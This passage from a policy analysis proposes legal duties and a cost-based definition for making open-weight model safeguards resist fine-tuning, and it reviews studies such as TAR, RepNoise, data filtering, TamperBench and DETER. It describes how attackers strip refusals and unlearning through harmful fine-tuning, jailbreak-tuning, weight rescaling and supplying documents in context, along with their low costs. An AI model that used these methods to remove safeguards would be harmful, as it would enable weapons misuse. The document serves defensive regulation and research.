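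Liability is much less useful against someone who strips a model's safeguards at home to help make a weapon. Courts impose it after the harm, and a person planning mass murder already faces the heaviest penalties available. Gomes accepts that liability doesn't address non-commercial misuse. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit a tamper-resistance duty to abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and to leave lesser harms to existing law.

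Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three policies: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and relying on existing liability law or voluntary guidance. They expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, partly because modifiers are numerous and varied. But they warn that original developers can't predict every modification, and that a broad duty might lead these developers to forbid harmless ones. A law could reduce both problems by specifying the modifications that safeguards must withstand.

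Legislators would also have to stop developers from passing the duty on by contract. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that made people take on liability for a violation in exchange for access to the developer's products (AGORA reproduces the text). Without a similar provision, a developer could publish its weights under a licence that made every downloader responsible for the safeguards.

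### Five forms of duty

A duty of **reasonable care** is the most flexible form. The developer must take sensible precautions against foreseeable modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The law doesn't prescribe a measurement, so a court would examine what the developer tested and how. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. To enforce the duty, the attorney general would have had to sue and show that the developer's care was inadequate.

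An earlier version of SB 1047 required more of developers. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for modifications after training. A law could combine this burden with a duty of reasonable care. Even then, a developer could write an impressive protocol, test its safeguard only against attacks it expected the safeguard to survive, and point out that its competitors did no more.

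**A fixed floor on re-training compute** replaces this judgment with a number. The law might require that nobody can restore a blocked ability with less than 10²¹ FLOP, which cost about $700 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The developer would have to measure the compute used by the most efficient successful attack it can find. Because testing can't prove that no attack needs less, a sensible rule would make the developer present its tests before release and let anyone challenge the result by demonstrating an attack that does.

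As hardware gets cheaper, a safeguard can keep meeting a floor set in FLOP even though an attack costs less and less. The same safeguard, unchanged, eventually falls below a floor set in money. A money floor can also include the cost of data and skilled labour.

If the law set a minimum number of FLOP needed to fine-tune away a safeguard, a developer could meet it by releasing a bigger model without improving the safeguard. The same fine-tuning run takes a hundred times more compute on a model with a hundred times as many parameters.

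A floor expressed in training steps would be even easier to meet without improving the safeguard. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, compared two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them trained on data from which the developers had filtered dangerous biology. They rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged. This raised the median number of steps it needed to reach 60% accuracy on the attack data from 125 to 225. The filtered model needed 150, so the unfiltered model now looked harder to re-train, although the change had required no further training or data. An attacker can also use rescaling to speed up recovery. In one run on a small model that had undergone unlearning, it cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

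**A floor set as a share of training compute** rises automatically with the size of the training run. At 0.1%, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have to withstand attacks of up to 10²² FLOP, or about $7,000 of computing. The developer would have to supply both the compute needed for the smallest successful attack and the model's training compute. If it bears the burden of proof for both, uncertainty about either should count against it. The Commission's 30% tolerance for estimates of training compute would therefore carry over to the floor.

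This form rewards the compute-saving techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. If a developer distils the model into an equally capable student with a tenth of the compute, the floor falls to 10²¹ FLOP and $700, so the law would require only a tenth of the resistance for a model that is just as dangerous. Drafters could prevent this by basing a student's floor on its teacher's training compute.

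**A pass mark on a prescribed test** gives developers the most certainty. The regulator publishes the attacks, the budget and the highest permitted score, and the developer has to show that its model does not exceed that score. Once a model passes, the regulator would have to show that the test was inadequate, which in practice means revising it. A developer could get around the rule by building a safeguard that resists only the published attacks.

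Small details of a test can determine its result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned models with various safeguards and then gave them a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model with the tamper-resistant training developed by Tamirisa and colleagues scored only 31% after 510 training steps when each step changed the weights very little. With changes ten times larger, it reached about 64% after roughly 66 steps. A regulator who prescribed testing only with the smaller changes would have passed the model.

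The same paper introduces SpecDef, a method that slows ordinary fine-tuning without changing a model's outputs. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo this kind of protection, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. They treat preventing accidental misuse and defending against motivated attackers as separate goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. A test that uses only ordinary fine-tuning can show that safeguards survive innocent adaptation, but if the law is meant to stop attackers, regulators need a test in which people try to get round the safeguards.

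**Disclosure alone** requires a developer to publish its results but sets no minimum level of tamper resistance. Unless the law prescribes a method, the developer chooses what to measure. To enforce this duty, a regulator would have to show that a statement was missing or misleading, and nobody would have to prove that the safeguard worked.

A developer can comply with such a law by publishing very little. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed leading companies' disclosures and found that the companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Meta's public account of its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 was one sentence saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on. In separate cybersecurity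 tests, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests. OpenAI's report on o1 was much better, with detailed results for versions with and without mitigations.

Bowen and colleagues want companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, using standard methods. The results would show what an attacker could gain by removing a safeguard but not how much the removal would cost, so a disclosure law on tamper resistance would have to require that figure too.

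### A specimen clause

The following clause uses a cost floor and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Drafters could set the floor as a fixed amount or as a share of training compute.

> Before releasing the weights of a model trained with more than ______ (covered compute), or allowing others to fine-tune it, a developer shall demonstrate that no method within ______ (attack family) can bring the model to ______ (capability target) at a total cost below ______ (required cost).

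**Covered compute.** If drafters did not fill in this blank, the clause would apply even to a student who publishes a small model. Using a figure from existing law, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, would spare developers a second calculation. The clause would also need a rule on which stages of training count, a lower figure for specialised biological models, and a provision for models distilled from large ones.

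The **capability target** is the test score at which a blocked ability counts as recovered. Without one, a developer could claim its safeguards had worked if the attacked model performed even slightly worse than an unprotected one. Guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so the target has to be well above that. The test also has to use questions that the attacker didn't train on. In the experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, the rescaled unfiltered model averaged 61.5% on its training questions after fine-tuning, but 42.7% on new ones. With a target of 60%, the attack would count as successful on the training questions but not on the new ones.

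The target should also represent help that people can't easily get elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other sources. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and models before deciding how much risk it adds. If an attacker can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a costly safeguard on the new one will prevent very little harm.

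**Attack family.** This blank specifies the methods the safeguard must withstand and the resources available to the attacker. A claim about the resources needed to defeat the safeguard has to hold for whichever successful method in the family needs the least, so adding a method can lower the measured amount but never raise it. No developer could demonstrate compliance with a clause that covered every conceivable method, including those nobody has invented. But if the clause named only one method, the developer could build a safeguard against that alone.

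Tse and colleagues list several kinds of tampering besides fine-tuning, including editing the weights directly, merging the model with another and distilling it. They also describe four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who don't alter weights;
- skilled developers, who have a single machine and public tools;
- professional teams, who can carry out full fine-tuning;
- well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to the original developer's.

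A tamper-resistance duty based on what ordinary users can do themselves would be too weak, because they can download a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed.

Drafters must also decide whether supplying a model with dangerous documents counts as tampering. Tse and colleagues point out that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied later. Data filtering will look much weaker if the clause counts this as tampering, but otherwise the clause will cover only attacks that restore the knowledge to the model's weights.

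**Required cost.** Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a clause that doesn't state how much an attack must cost would be impossible to satisfy. Writing "a reasonable cost" would turn the clause back into a duty of reasonable care. The figure needs a unit, and the clause must specify whether the total includes collecting data, preparing the weights and failed attempts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues count only training steps and note that a guarantee about compute must state any preparation cost separately. Finding a new attack may take an expert months, but once somebody publishes the method, later attackers need only prepare and run it. The clause would therefore be safer if it counted only the cost of repeating an attack.

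## Defining the cost of re-training a safeguarded model

The re-training cost of a safeguarded model is the least an attacker must spend on further training to restore a blocked ability to a stated level. A law that sets a floor on this cost needs a definition precise enough for two laboratories to test the same model and report the same quantity. Researchers have already worked out most of this definition, but usually to compare safeguards with each other, whereas a legal floor also has to relate to what an attacker can afford.

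### From one attack to a legal definition

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues start with a single attack on a single model. The attacker has some data on the blocked subject and a fixed training procedure, which specifies the weights to change, the size of each change and the way to sample the data. Training proceeds in updates, also called steps. After each update, the model's loss on the attack data measures how badly it predicts that data. The *loss hitting time* is the number of updates it takes for the loss to fall to a chosen level, ε:

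hitting time = the smallest number of updates after which expected loss ≤ ε

The formula uses the expected loss because the procedure may pick data at random, so the same attack can produce a different loss each time. If the loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite.

A legal definition has to measure the compute needed to reach a capability target, rather than the number of updates needed to reach a given loss. That compute has to include any used to prepare the weights. The definition should also cover a whole family of attacks.

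The definition needs a condition on general ability too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues define resistance as the number of steps needed to fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose without degrading its original performance. Without some such condition, an attack could count as successful even if it left the model unable to write a coherent paragraph. The full definition is then:

re-training cost = min C(A), over every attack A in the family with S(A) ≥ p and G(A) ≥ q

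C(A) is the compute that attack A uses. S(A) is the attacked model's score on the blocked ability, and p is the capability target. G(A) is the model's score on a test of general ability, and q is the lowest value of G(A) that still counts.

Drafters should probably set q well below the original model's score. Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't mind if the model has become worse at unrelated tasks, so a high q would let a developer dismiss successful attacks. The released model needs a separate, stricter condition to rule out safeguards that make it useless.

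Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, use nearly the same formula. They define the cost of adapting a model as the minimum over all strategies that reach a target performance, but they test general ability only in the released model. They also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the safeguard works. Lawmakers should assume this too, because a developer can't count on keeping its method secret once thousands of people have the weights.

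In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) instead fix the attacker's budget and look for the highest score that any attack within it can reach. If that score is below the target, the re-training cost must be above the budget. This is convenient for a regulator because testers can set the budget at the legal floor and check whether any attack reaches the target score, without having to find the exact cost.

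### Why it has to be a minimum

The cost of re-training should be defined as the least compute that a successful attack needs, rather than the compute a typical attack uses, because an attacker can choose the method. The size of each training step, which determined whether the safeguard from Tamirisa and colleagues seemed to hold, also changes how much compute it takes to undo other safeguards. In the same tests, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues restored another model's knowledge of dangerous biology in 120 steps with the smallest step size and 20 with the largest.

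*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared five optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, and found that three of them failed to test the safeguards. One damaged every model's general ability so badly that the result was useless. Another recovered nothing from any of the models, so a developer that tested only with that optimizer would have reported perfect resistance for every safeguard in the study, good or bad.

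Developers have a reason to stop testing their safeguard once it has survived a few attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other teams the best defences withstand only several hundred.

Even the format in which testers save a model can hide a successful attack. Proud and Fram removed some of a model's ability to program in Perl, then restored it by fine-tuning on a few examples. The attack that changed the weights least lost 82% of the recovered performance when they evaluated the model in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for released weights, because rounding erased most of the changes. Attacks with changes ten times larger kept almost all of their gains. An attacker can also run the model in a more precise format, so the attack family should allow this.

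The same attack can take more training in one run than in another. In the experiments by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, one safeguard took an average of 300 steps to break at the smallest setting, with a standard deviation of 181. A regulator who recorded only the luckiest run would understate the cost. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker should expect to need five attempts on average, so C(A) should be the expected cost of repeating the attack until it succeeds. The minimum is then the lowest expected cost among the attack methods.

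### What the figure assumes

The re-training cost depends heavily on the capability target. Sakamoto and colleagues altered a small language model to make it harder to fine-tune. The altered model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach the same level, which was the best the altered model could do. But the original could go on to a better result that the altered model never reached. If that result had been the target, the measured cost would have been infinite.

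The choice between two safeguards can also depend on the target. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. The largest model had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model protected by a rival method, which filters individual tokens, needed 0.23 million. On medical exam questions, however, the two models had about the same loss by the end of a longer attack. The first method would therefore score about nine times better under a law that used text prediction as its target, but might score little better under one that used exam questions.

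The format of a question can even determine whether there is any lost knowledge to recover. Proud and Fram used an unlearning method to make models forget geography. After the deepest edits, the models picked the correct completion of a sentence only 47% to 60% of the time. But when the researchers asked about each candidate answer separately and ranked the candidates by the probability of "yes", the models chose correctly every time. The re-training cost measured in the second format would be zero. Since an attacker can ask questions in any format, S(A) should be the highest score across a set of formats, as in Proud and Fram's definition.

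Drafters must also decide what data to assume the attacker already has. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that attackers who have the examples a model was made to forget can recover much more than attackers who use indirect substitutes. A developer could therefore greatly raise the measured cost of re-training its model by testing only with substitutes. If the dangerous material is in published papers, drafters should assume that the attacker has it. If the material is secret or hard to prepare, the cost of obtaining it is a real obstacle, but regulators should record that cost separately from compute because a single leak could remove it.

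The cost of re-training also depends on whether it includes failed trials. Sakamoto and colleagues include them, so if an attacker has to search for a workable learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, the search counts toward the total. Their own attacker tried four learning rates. If each run used the same amount of compute, counting all four would make the total four times that of a single run.

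Including the search for a working attack gives a fair measure of the compute the first attacker uses. A floor based on the compute needed to repeat a known attack would exclude the search, though developers could report it separately. Runs that fail by chance would still count, because anyone who repeats the attack will have some of them.

### Comparing the units

Researchers express re-training cost in at least six ways, and the same safeguard can look better or worse depending on the unit, as Glarou and Jaggi's experiments show. The table compares their smallest and largest models, with document filtering alone and with filtering plus suppression, their name for extra training that makes the model worse at medicine. The re-training target is the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi reported the token counts and the ratios. The FLOP figures follow from the six-operations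 rule, and the shares are based on their use of about 20 pre-training tokens per parameter.

| Cost of reaching the target | Filtering, 113 million parameters | Filtering, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering and suppression, 113 million parameters | Filtering and suppression, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |
| FLOP | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
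| Share of pre-training compute | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | 0.017% | 0.010% |
| Multiple of the cost with filtering alone | 1 | 1 | 3.05 | 20.36 |

**Steps** are the least useful unit for a law. A step takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it can include any amount of data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning attacks of about 10,000 steps on its filtered models, with 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens in each step. With batches as large as those in pre-training, the same text would have taken only 73 steps.

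Counting tokens accounts for batch size, but not for model size or differences in the work needed for each token. Training the model that Sakamoto and colleagues altered takes a lot of resources because the computer has to store or recalculate many intermediate results. The attacker needed 4.8 times as many tokens and, with recalculation, eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, which raised the ratio to 6.4 when measured in operations.

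**FLOP** reflect both the amount of data and the size of the model, so they are the natural unit for a law that already counts training compute. But they rise with model size. With filtering alone, the attack on the larger model in the table took slightly fewer tokens than the attack on the smaller one, but seven times as many FLOP. FLOP also exclude the time chips spend waiting for data. For the model altered by Sakamoto and colleagues, the ratio was 6.4 in FLOP and 109 in GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. The researchers warn that 109 overstates the burden on an attacker with better software, so much of the apparent protection could disappear without any change to the model.

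Monetary cost is the measure closest to what deters an attacker. But it depends on chip prices and how efficiently the attacker uses the chips, so two testers can get different figures for the same attack.

**A share of training compute** falls when a developer trains a model for longer, even if the attack takes just as much compute as before. If a developer trains the same model on ten times as much text, and an attacker still needs the same number of tokens to restore the blocked ability, the share falls to a tenth. Similarly, among the models with suppression in the table, the attack on the larger one needed more than five times as many tokens as the attack on the smaller one, but a smaller share of pre-training compute.

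**Excess over an unprotected model** is the extra training needed to teach the safeguarded model some material, compared with a model that never learned it and has no special protection. In tests by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, took about 252 steps to relearn a skill that they had scrubbed from it. A copy that had never learned the skill took about 75, so the excess was about 177 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was also worse at the tasks that the scrubbed model was meant to keep.

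This unit helps researchers find out whether a safeguard does more than leave a model without certain knowledge. If a law set a minimum in this unit, a good safeguard could fail to meet it. For example, if a developer protects a model only by filtering its training data, the excess could be close to zero even when teaching the model the missing material takes a lot of compute.

Ratios are just as easy to misread. Suppression multiplied the compute needed to attack the largest model in the table by 20, but at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP cost less than one cent. These are small research models, and the figure is unlikely to apply to large ones. It still shows that a ratio alone is a poor guide to how much money an attacker has to spend.

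In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) report a ratio that is even easier to mistake for an attacker's cost. For their largest models, filtering individual tokens slowed learning about medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. They calculated this by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. The factor of 7,000 therefore measures how little the model has learned about medicine before anyone attacks it. In their fine-tuning attacks, the filtered models were ten times as robust as models protected by a leading unlearning method.

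No unit is reliable enough to use alone, but FLOP seem the best measure, since a regulator can recalculate them from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the training method. The developer should report all of these, along with the GPU-hours, so that the regulator can work out the cost in money at current prices.

### A worked example

The attack on the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues shows how these units fit together. The models have about 6.9 billion parameters, and the attackers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The six-operations rule gives:

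6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is the compute for an attack that updates every parameter. Half of the runs instead trained small sets of added weights, which takes somewhat less compute.

The original training used 550 billion tokens, so its compute was about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the same rule, and the attack used about 0.055% of that. O'Brien and colleagues put the training compute higher, at 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, because their chips performed about 8.3 operations per parameter for each token, mainly because they recalculated results to save memory. Dividing the attack's 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by this larger figure gives 0.04%. A law that measures an attack as a share of training compute should require developers to count both in the same way, because the choice of method could otherwise change the result by more than a quarter.

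O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood an attack of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This figure is not the compute needed to re-train them. A successful attack would have set an upper limit on that compute, but because this one failed, it shows only that this kind of attack needs more than 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A better method might need less.

The estimated dollar cost depends on how much of the real computing job the calculation includes. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price per operation, the attack would cost about $9. A second estimate uses the speed of the original training run, which processed 550 billion tokens in 15,632 GPU-hours. At that speed, the attack would take about nine GPU-hours, or $27 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

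O'Brien and colleagues report that the actual attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If that is the time for one run, each run used 34 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as the calculation predicts, and cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. Fine-tuning in small batches on two chips probably uses them less efficiently than a carefully tuned training run on 128.

An estimate published in 2026 put the cost of the same attack at about $200. It included no calculation, but 34 GPU-hours at $6 each would cost $204, and $6 is a plausible price for someone who rents a few chips at short notice. Simple GPU arithmetic gives tens of dollars because it assumes the attacker uses chips as efficiently as a large developer and rents them as cheaply. An attacker with better software could get much closer to the lower figure, so a cautious regulator would use it.

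### The from-scratch ceiling

The most a safeguard can cost an attacker is the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same ability. Sakamoto and colleagues limit their attacker's budget to far less than the cost of pre-training an equivalent model or distilling one from the protected model's outputs. They treat those two costs as similar and state that no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either.

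For the models in the worked example, training from scratch took 15,632 GPU-hours, which costs about $47,000 at $3 an hour. That is roughly 460 times the GPU-hours used in the attack, so a safeguard could in principle be much stronger than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested before it reached this ceiling.

For legal purposes, the ceiling on tamper resistance is often lower than the cost of training the whole model again, because an attacker needs only the dangerous ability, and a smaller or more specialised model may be enough. For example, a specialised model trained with 10²³ FLOP might match the biology knowledge of a large model trained with 10²⁵. At the 2024 prices, the large model would cost $7 million to train and the specialised one $70,000. Making the safeguard cost more than $70,000 to remove would then add no protection, because the attacker would train the specialised model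 instead.

Copying the ability from another model can take even less compute. An attacker might distil it from a more capable model, or fine-tune a different open-weight model with weaker safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model so that others could compare it with the filtered one, so anyone who wants what the filter removed can download the unfiltered model. This does no harm in a study that uses a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but it shows that releases outside a developer's control can lower the maximum compute an attacker would need.

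A legislator could deal with this by capping the required cost at the cost of the cheapest alternative. The developer would then have to identify that alternative and estimate its cost. The regulator should be sceptical of both, because a developer with a weak safeguard would benefit from claiming that the same ability is already cheap to get elsewhere.

### Measured costs and certificates

Testers measure the re-training cost by carrying out attacks. If they restore the blocked ability with 10²⁰ FLOP, the re-training cost is at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The true minimum may be much lower, because an attack that nobody has tried might need less compute.

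A certificate is a proof in the other direction. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define it as a lower bound on the hitting time, calculated from some property of the released model. They call it *attack-relative* if it holds for one specified attack and *robust* if it holds for every attack in a family. For the cost in a law, a robust certificate would have this form:

certified bound ≤ re-training cost ≤ cheapest successful attack found

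A developer has shown that it complies if the certified lower bound is above the legal floor, and has failed if somebody finds an attack that needs less compute than the floor. If neither has happened, regulators have to judge how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks.

A certificate holds only for the family of attacks it covers, and only if its assumptions are true. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that their alteration multiplies the cost of fine-tuning by a factor that grows as the added layers get thinner. The proof applies to an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning and stores every intermediate result. It assumes that the altered model needs no more tokens than the original, and that a chip's speed depends on how much data fits in its memory. An attacker can instead recalculate some of the results, as the researchers did in their own tests. The proof helps explain why the alteration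 works, but a regulator couldn't rely on it against attackers who use a different method.

To certify a safeguard, researchers would have to limit how much progress any allowed attack could make at every stage of training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that measuring how much harmful information remains in the released model isn't enough for this.

The difference affects how the specimen clause should be worded. The clause requires a developer to demonstrate that "no method" in the attack family can restore the ability below the required cost, which, taken literally, requires a robust certificate. If legislators want to accept measured costs, they should instead require that no such method has been found after a search of a stated size by people with a stated level of skill. The law would then have to specify who carries out the search, because a developer can always produce a high measured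 cost by searching badly.

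## Measuring the cost: what safeguards have withstood

Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance to fine-tuning by attacking it, and the result depends heavily on how hard they try. Safeguards that rely on training a model to refuse or to forget have usually failed within a few hundred steps when another team attacked them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has the best record, withstanding 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but a 2026 experiment raises doubts about how testers have measured its advantage.

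### TAR and its re-evaluation

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues described their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), as the first to withstand a rigorous set of fine-tuning attacks. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They first used ordinary unlearning to scramble the model's internal response to dangerous material, then ran 750 rounds of further training. In each round, they simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measured how well the attacked model handled the dangerous material, and adjusted the original weights to make the same attacks less effective. They also penalised changes to how the model processed harmless text.

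The choice of reward during rehearsal made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the model learned to raise the error sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

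They tested the result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself hazardous. They used up to 26 attacks, most of 500 steps. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%. The score of a model protected by RMU, a standard unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

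TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on subjects unrelated to the blocked biology, from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

The 35.2% is an average over all the attacks, but the compute needed for re-training depends on whichever successful attack uses the least. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that resistance varied when an attack differed from those rehearsed in training.

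TAR's developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in an earlier version of their paper, but only hundreds in the later version. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

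Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test five times with the original model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model with almost the same harmfulness score as the model without RepNoise. When they turned the shuffling off, they got the published result again. The developers had reported their result accurately, but it depended on the order of the examples. TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues repeated its original attacks with different random choices.

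One unsuccessful run of an attack proves little. If the attack works one time in five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. With five independent runs, the chance that all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The tester would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Qi and colleagues found that the results could also change substantially when they ran the same attack with different software, slightly altered the training settings, or changed the wording around the test questions. They tested only the kind of attack that each team had claimed to resist, so the failures did not come from defining tampering too broadly. They accepted that both methods might still make tampering harder for an attacker in some cases.

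### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without dangerous biology in the training data. To build the filter, they used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. They kept training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, without further checks. They ran the rest through a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. For the strictest version of the filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training.

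O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Before any attack, the filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

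The filtered models then resisted four fine-tuning runs of about 10,000 steps, each on roughly 300 million tokens of biology text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore also protects against people accidentally removing the safeguard while adapting a model for harmless purposes.

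This is the strongest published resistance to fine-tuning in a language model of this size, but by the estimates in the previous section, the attack cost only $9 to $200. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology questions. A much more capable model would know more of the surrounding science, which might help it relearn the missing part faster, and these experiments can't rule that out.

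Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. They point out that someone who can find the right abstract can also read it, so the model may add little in such cases.

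O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, reasoning that an attacker would have to correct it first. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Teams test their safeguards in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench*, published in February 2026, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against a common set of nine attacks. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, and one that changes the model's internal signals without changing its weights.

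The researchers tried 40 sets of training choices for each combination of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

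Their first finding was that jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get around refusals, was usually the most damaging attack. One version scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. Its average was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so a tester who left it out would usually have reached much the same conclusion.

The second finding was that training a base model to be an assistant can make it more or less harmful after tampering, depending on the model family. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the assistants were generally a little less harmful after tampering than their base versions. In Meta's Llama 3 family, they were generally more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they had stopped refusing. A regulator therefore can't assume that test results for a base model also apply to the assistant built from it.

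The defences largely failed. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, while the unprotected model scored 45%. The researchers traced 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. In smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning removed refusals about as thoroughly as it had in the 8-billion-parameter versions.

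Some of the defences did much better against a weak version of the attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, tuned for this test, cut the harmfulness of a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every defence in the comparison still left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful version of one Qwen3 model produced one whose general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. It complied with harmful requests but would probably have been of little practical help.

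*TamperBench* shows how much harm an attacker can restore within a given search, rather than the least compute that would restore it. Its results therefore put an upper limit on the compute needed to remove these models' refusals. The researchers didn't test models trained on filtered data, so the poor results don't apply to filtering.

### Suppression and weight locking

Two methods from 2026 take different approaches to making fine-tuning harder. DETER, from Glarou and Jaggi, combines filtering with suppression, the extra training that makes a model worse at medicine. They filtered out 20% of the text and took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Both filtering and suppression have to happen during pre-training, so a developer can't add them just before release.

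For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as many tokens to undo DETER as to undo filtering alone. Applying RMU after filtering multiplied the number of tokens needed by only about 1.5. These figures are averages over three runs, using the training choices that worked best for the attacker. DETER was fairly selective. The model's error on general text rose by only 0.01 compared with an unfiltered model. Its error rose by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.59 on questions about biology, a neighbouring subject, so DETER did some damage there too.

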